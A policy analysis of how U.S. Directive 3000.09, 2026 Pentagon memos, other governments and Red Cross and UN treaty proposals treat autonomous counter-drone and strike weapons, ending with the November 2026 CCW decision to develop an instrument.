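Under Pentagon rules, a gun that fires automatically at incoming drones can be fielded with fewer senior approvals than a drone that searches for trucks to attack. Few governments distinguish defence from attack so plainly in their rules. The main treaty proposals mostly classify weapons by what they target and where they are used.

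### What the American directive asks for

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 U.S. government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

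The primer also explains that judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who picks a search area before launch has therefore exercised some judgement, even if nobody can reach the drone afterwards. An article in War on the Rocks favours this wording over phrases such as "in the loop" or "on the loop", which it argues falsely imply a constant oversight that even conventional weapons lack. But the standard is hard to fail because it has no fixed content. Someone still has to decide how much judgement a ship's gun and a truck-hunting drone each need, and for some weapons the directive leaves that decision to a few senior officials.

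Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service they review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check that it finishes its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, that its design takes account of risks to anything that isn't a target, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

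The directive bans no type of weapon, although many people inside and outside the department believe it does, according to Lawfare. It also excuses four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, in local defence of staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks;
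- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include many jammers.

Defensive weapons excused from the full approval process must still, on paper, meet the same standard of control as other weapons. They need testing, a legal review, trained operators and appropriate human judgement, and officials must record why they excused them.

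The exemption that covers the air base's guns requires more than a defensive purpose. The weapon must have a supervisor, target equipment and protect people, and the attack must be either urgent or too large to handle one drone at a time. Most of these conditions often accompany defence, but the exemption lists them separately. It doesn't require cleared airspace, so it applies equally to a base beside a busy airport and one in an empty desert.

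The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles depends more heavily on whether the weapon is used for defence or attack. It applies even when no attack is urgent and no life is at stake. Read literally, it might let a supervised drone destroy a missile launcher that is tracking another drone. The launcher probably has a crew, and the directive doesn't say whether crewed equipment counts as "materiel", a term it leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary. The fourth exemption applies to both defence and attack, so an autonomous jammer doesn't need the senior review even if it supports an attack.

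### An interceptor and a strike drone under the directive

Suppose the American air force wants an interceptor that finds and destroys Shaheds by itself around a staffed base, while an operator watches and can call it off. The interceptor is autonomous because nobody selects each Shahed, but it does not need the senior review because it is supervised, its targets are equipment, and it defends a staffed base against raids.

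The strike drone searches a town for military trucks. Nobody has selected a particular truck or group of trucks, so the drone is autonomous. Because it is attacking, it needs both rounds of senior approval. Small changes to either case can change the result.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised interceptor, staffed base under a drone raid | No | Meets every condition for local defence |
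| Same interceptor, unstaffed fuel depot | Apparently yes | No people at the site |
| Interceptor designed to keep hunting without a link | Yes | The operator can't stop it |
| Supervised interceptor that also hunts lorries | Yes | Outside local defence |
| Strike drone that a pilot locks onto one truck | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Strike drone searching a town for trucks | Yes | Autonomous attack |
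| Supervised strike drone, uncrewed radars on an empty island | Yes | Autonomous attack |

The directive may not apply at all to a strike drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, because it excludes munitions that operators guide by hand, such as wire-guided ones.

The radar and depot cases are awkward for the policy. The drone over the empty island needs more signatures than the interceptor at the base because of its role, even though it threatens fewer bystanders than most air defence does. The unstaffed depot is as much a defensive case as the base, but it loses the exemption because nobody is there to protect.

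Sending the truck-hunting drone to senior officials makes sense because its software could be reliable at the front but wrong about half the time in a town. If the officials approved it for the front, using it in a substantially different environment or against a substantially different set of targets would need a new approval. An exempt interceptor doesn't need approval from the three officials, even when it moves from a desert to the edge of an airport. The military service using it must still watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing.

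Under the directive, regional commanders may not let anyone use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. This restriction covers crews who want to use an interceptor against a lorry, but the rule itself does not require software that would prevent such an attack.

### American changes during 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. By early December there was no public report of a revision. One may still exist, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of changes within 30 days but not to announce them. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

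The memorandum contains conflicting signs of what the update will say. It calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. If applied literally, this requirement would be very hard to meet with a strike drone that hunts for targets without a communications link, but easy to meet with guns that have an officer beside them. But the memorandum also blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and a senior review could easily be described that way. It doesn't mention a separate standard for defence.

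The Pentagon has since sped up approvals for defence separately from attack. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in late September. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data, and must not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must document the reason and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

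*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new version of the guidance followed on 5 November. The new version tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", and says protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". It also removes a line about coordinating fielding reviews with a particular Pentagon lawyer, and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. Nobody has publicly explained the change, and it may only be a correction to the organisation chart.

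None of this authorises a gun to fire without a person. According to the September release, the rules on operational use stay the same, and the directive's senior review still applies to any counter-drone weapon that isn't exempt. Ten days may also be enough for a lawyer to read a complete file, since the period starts only when the information arrives, though the testing behind that file takes much longer.

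The incentives are more worrying, because an official who refuses must justify the refusal, while the published requirements include no matching record for an approval that goes wrong. The memo therefore covers the harm from missed shots but not from wrong ones, such as the laser shot at a Border Protection drone in February. Wrong shots are a serious risk in American airspace, where friendly drones and airliners far outnumber hostile drones. Reusing old approvals carries a similar risk, because test data from one base can show how well a classifier recognises a quadcopter but not how many harmless ones fly past another base.

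In October the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a review of AI projects at the Pentagon. It surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project in service. The office that teaches those tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

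The survey doesn't show that anyone has broken the directive, because some of the ten projects were at an early stage, some were tools and not weapons, and the tenets are guidance. But it makes the annual revisions look less reassuring, because both the directive and the memorandum depend on people to monitor weapons after they enter service.

On 30 September, Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and aims for a first working version by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. The law firm Greenberg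 Traurig says instead, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), that the president can create one under existing law, but that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly and win "the cost exchange". That mission covers both interceptors and strike drones, and one Pentagon portfolio manager already handles both. The people buying the drones will therefore treat the two roles together, although the directive still has reviewers treat them separately. Separate review becomes harder if both roles share one airframe and one software library.

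### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

The most ambitious proposal for the overdue revision is from Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, who want to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands other weapons. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a drone or on a server that directs a hundred of them.

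Bondar and Mande illustrate the problem with battlefield networks such as Ukraine's Delta. A simple drone that flies to the coordinates it receives doesn't select a target. If software chose the coordinates and sent the drone with no person involved, officials who inspected only the drone would miss the most important decision. Bondar and Mande add that the June memorandum already treats AI as a stack of layers and puts accountability at every level of command, so a definition that covers only the munition would leave out the layer that chooses the target.

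People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them. CSIS took much the same view of the Pentagon's directive before its 2023 revision. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, it saw a need only for repairs, such as removing a job title that no longer existed.

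There is a decent case for the narrower course. The current definition uses the term "weapon system", which can reasonably include the server as well as the drone, and it already discusses software that finds, tracks and prioritises targets. It could be extended to cover the server that sends out simple drones by adding one sentence stating that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets.

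Bondar and Mande's wording could cover much more than that. Immediately after their definition, they apply a different test, saying the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Ukraine's Avengers software does not meet the definition, because people validate its detections and decide what to attack. It could easily meet the broader test, as could a program that forecasts where ammunition will run short. If three senior officials had to approve every update to such programs, they would soon do so without reading them.

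The narrower definition would also affect attack more than defence. Software that assigns interceptors to incoming drones could usually qualify for the local-defence exemption, which already mentions networked weapons away from the base they protect. However, software that assigns strike drones to trucks without human involvement would need full review.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

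Some of the software in that layer may come from commercial AI companies. One of them, Anthropic, had a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, when it objected to the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI opposes lethal autonomous weapons altogether, but both think the technology isn't ready.

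That objection allows for an exception for air defence in some surroundings. A model that makes too many mistakes to be used over a crowded town might still be good enough over a closed airfield, though not beside a civilian airport. A company worried about readiness would therefore want to know where a customer meant to use its model, because a promise that the use was "defensive" wouldn't be enough.

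Companies also have trouble checking whether a person is responsible for the use of force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lists such responsibility among the company's main safety principles, and OpenAI relies partly on classifiers to police how customers use its models. A source quoted by Transformer said the classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed the decision to attack a target. Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI doesn't get to make operational decisions about what the Pentagon does with its technology.

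The June memorandum supports the government's position in this argument without naming any company. It orders agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can block, disable or secretly change an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

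Air defence gives the government a good argument against letting suppliers keep a remote off switch. If a supplier could switch off a base's targeting software during a raid, an unelected private company would be deciding whether the people there were protected. But this doesn't justify requiring a company to sell its model for a use in which it expects the model to fail. The maker often knows more about the model's errors than the buyer does, so its refusal to sell is useful information for whoever conducts the weapons review.

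### What other governments say and do

Ukraine's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack is stricter than American policy, even if its tests in Crimea have gone further. If its Octopus interceptor really needs no approval for each interception, then in practice, if not in a published rule, Ukraine already accepts less human control in defence than in attack.

Russia has long argued that existing law is enough, and in November it opposed binding rules, along with the United States and Israel. It has also probably fielded the V2U, a strike drone that picks its own targets. CSIS says that Russia develops it without the ethical and regulatory limits that bind Western forces. CSIS is an American think tank describing an adversary, but nothing in Russia's conduct at the talks contradicts its account, and Russia's policy and practice are fairly consistent.

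Israel's Harpy, an attack drone that hunts radars, chooses its own targets, while crews generally authorise launches by Iron Dome, a defensive system. A rule that assumed defence was more automated than attack would be wrong about these two systems.

In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but it defined "unacceptable" so narrowly that hardly any weapon would be banned. A weapon had to be lethal, involve no person at any stage, be impossible to stop, strike indiscriminately and keep learning on its own beyond what people expected. A drone sent to search a town for targets probably wouldn't meet all five conditions, since a person launches it and its software doesn't learn in flight. China could therefore support such a ban and give up almost nothing. There is little public evidence about how its forces use autonomy.

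Britain's 2011 definition set the bar nearly as high. It required a machine able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticises as closer to a self-aware machine than to anything a state would build. By 2022 the government instead said it opposed weapons without meaningful and "context-appropriate" human involvement throughout their life. This position covers real weapons but is open to interpretation. British help with Octopus is consistent with it if operator supervision and careful testing count as involvement, but not if a person has to approve each target.

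### The Red Cross's proposals and which counter-drone weapons pass

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those that directly target people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the committee repeated both demands after the November conference and called for restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

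It had described those restrictions in 2021. Under them, autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars. States should limit the area, duration and scale of their use so that a person can judge each specific attack. They should also limit where the weapons are used, for example to places with no civilians or civilian objects, and make sure someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

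Nothing in this list mentions defence. The table shows how the list applies to several weapons, and the borderline results depend on how strictly one reads the limits.

| Weapon | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised guns at a remote air base, closed airspace | Pass | Military objects, small area, short time, no civilians |
| The same guns beside an airport | Fail | Civilian aircraft nearby |
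| Autonomous interceptors over a city | Fail on a strict reading | Residents beneath the wreckage |
| Automatic counterstrike on a drone's crew | Banned | Targets people |
| Strike drone searching a town for trucks | Fail | Civilians present, and nobody can stop it |
| Supervised strike drone, uncrewed radars on an empty island | Pass | Same reasons as the remote guns |

The answer is the same for the remote guns and the island drone, as one would expect if using a weapon for defence rather than attack makes no difference in itself, but the American directive treats the two differently.

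A strict limit on the settings where autonomous weapons may be used would forbid autonomous interceptors over and around Ukraine's cities, where the country most needs fast interception. Crews would have to approve every interception, and in a large raid they might not approve them all in time. A drone that gets through can kill more people than its wreckage would if it were shot down, so the rule could lead to the deaths of civilians it was meant to protect.

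A treaty could keep most of the protection. The Red Cross offered places without civilians as one example of a limit on where autonomous weapons may be used, so a treaty could set a different limit for uncrewed targets in the air. It could require closed airspace, a minimum height and a map of where wreckage would do least harm. A state could also hire more operators or intercept drones further away. But an exception for cities would be justified by the danger of letting the drone through, and that argument would equally support a supervised strike on a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

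The ban on targeting people also needs a clearer boundary. A drone that hunts soldiers plainly breaks it. On the usual reading, a drone that hunts trucks does not directly target a person, even though it will probably kill the driver, and neither does a gun that fires at crewed jets. Both still have to satisfy the other limits. Preventing mistaken deaths from the two weapons most likely to cause them, Patriot-style batteries and truck-hunting drones, therefore depends on the rules about the setting in which they are used.

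### The experts' text

The CCW already has protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The elements its expert group agreed in September 2026 could lead to another protocol.

Drafts of the experts' text from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the one campaigners prefer, which helped keep both sides in the talks. But most of the dispute now depends on how governments interpret "context". A government could argue, based on the surroundings, that supervised fire is appropriate over an air base and individual approval is appropriate in a town. It could also argue that any defensive use counts as a separate context. The text would need examples to rule out the second reading.

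The group declined to base its description of these weapons on their design purpose, and so rejected one way of creating an exception for defensive weapons. Later negotiators could still write different rules for a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts for targets.

The CCW discusses "lethal" autonomous weapons, whereas the American directive also covers non-lethal force. This difference could matter a good deal, because a state might claim that a gun built to shoot only uncrewed drones isn't lethal and so needs no rules. Its shells and the wreckage of the drones it hits can still kill people, and so can the gun itself if its software mistakes an air ambulance for a drone. A workable instrument would have to cover such a gun but treat it leniently where justified.

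### The decision of 21 November

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews quotes the Red Cross's figure of 163 states in favour. The CCW, where the talks take place, has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states have no vote there. General Assembly resolutions don't oblige states to negotiate, and the CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

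The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules quickly, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent hours on the final night arguing over a few words.

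Julien Thoeni, the conference's Swiss president, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Thoeni said the work would establish which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The same procedural dispute prevented the conference from reviewing how well states comply with the existing convention.

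Reactions depended on what people had expected. Thoeni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the outcome a significant achievement, and Nakamitsu stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

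Supporters of a binding treaty say that general law leaves too many questions open, because people can't reliably predict what these weapons will hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. Delay is also risky, because drone warfare can change within months and the expert group has until late 2028.

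The first American argument against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons is that the law of armed conflict already applies to them. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, also argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Senior officials have said that the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

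The accuracy argument is sound for terminal guidance and for guns that compute where wreckage will fall. It is much weaker against the treaty most supporters want. Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross would ban weapons that target people or that nobody can adequately predict or control, and would only regulate the rest, so pilots could still use software to steer a drone into a truck they have chosen. The worry about competitors is harder to dismiss, because states can't easily check how much a rival leaves to software. A state that obeyed the rule would have to trust that its enemy did too, or accept some disadvantage to limit its own mistakes.

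Air defence is a poor reason to oppose binding rules in general. The main proposals would have little effect on supervised guns at remote bases and on warships, and negotiators could address the specific complaint from defenders of cities with an exception. If opponents have another reason to avoid binding commitments, it is more likely to concern strike drones.

Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare a process outside the CCW, where no single country could block the result. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, since its supporters negotiated it on their own after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to leave because they feared a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty like this could come sooner and be stricter than anything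 the CCW produces, but it would probably bind few of the states that have used such weapons in war. The states nearest to Russia would want to know before signing whether it let their interceptors fire over their own cities.
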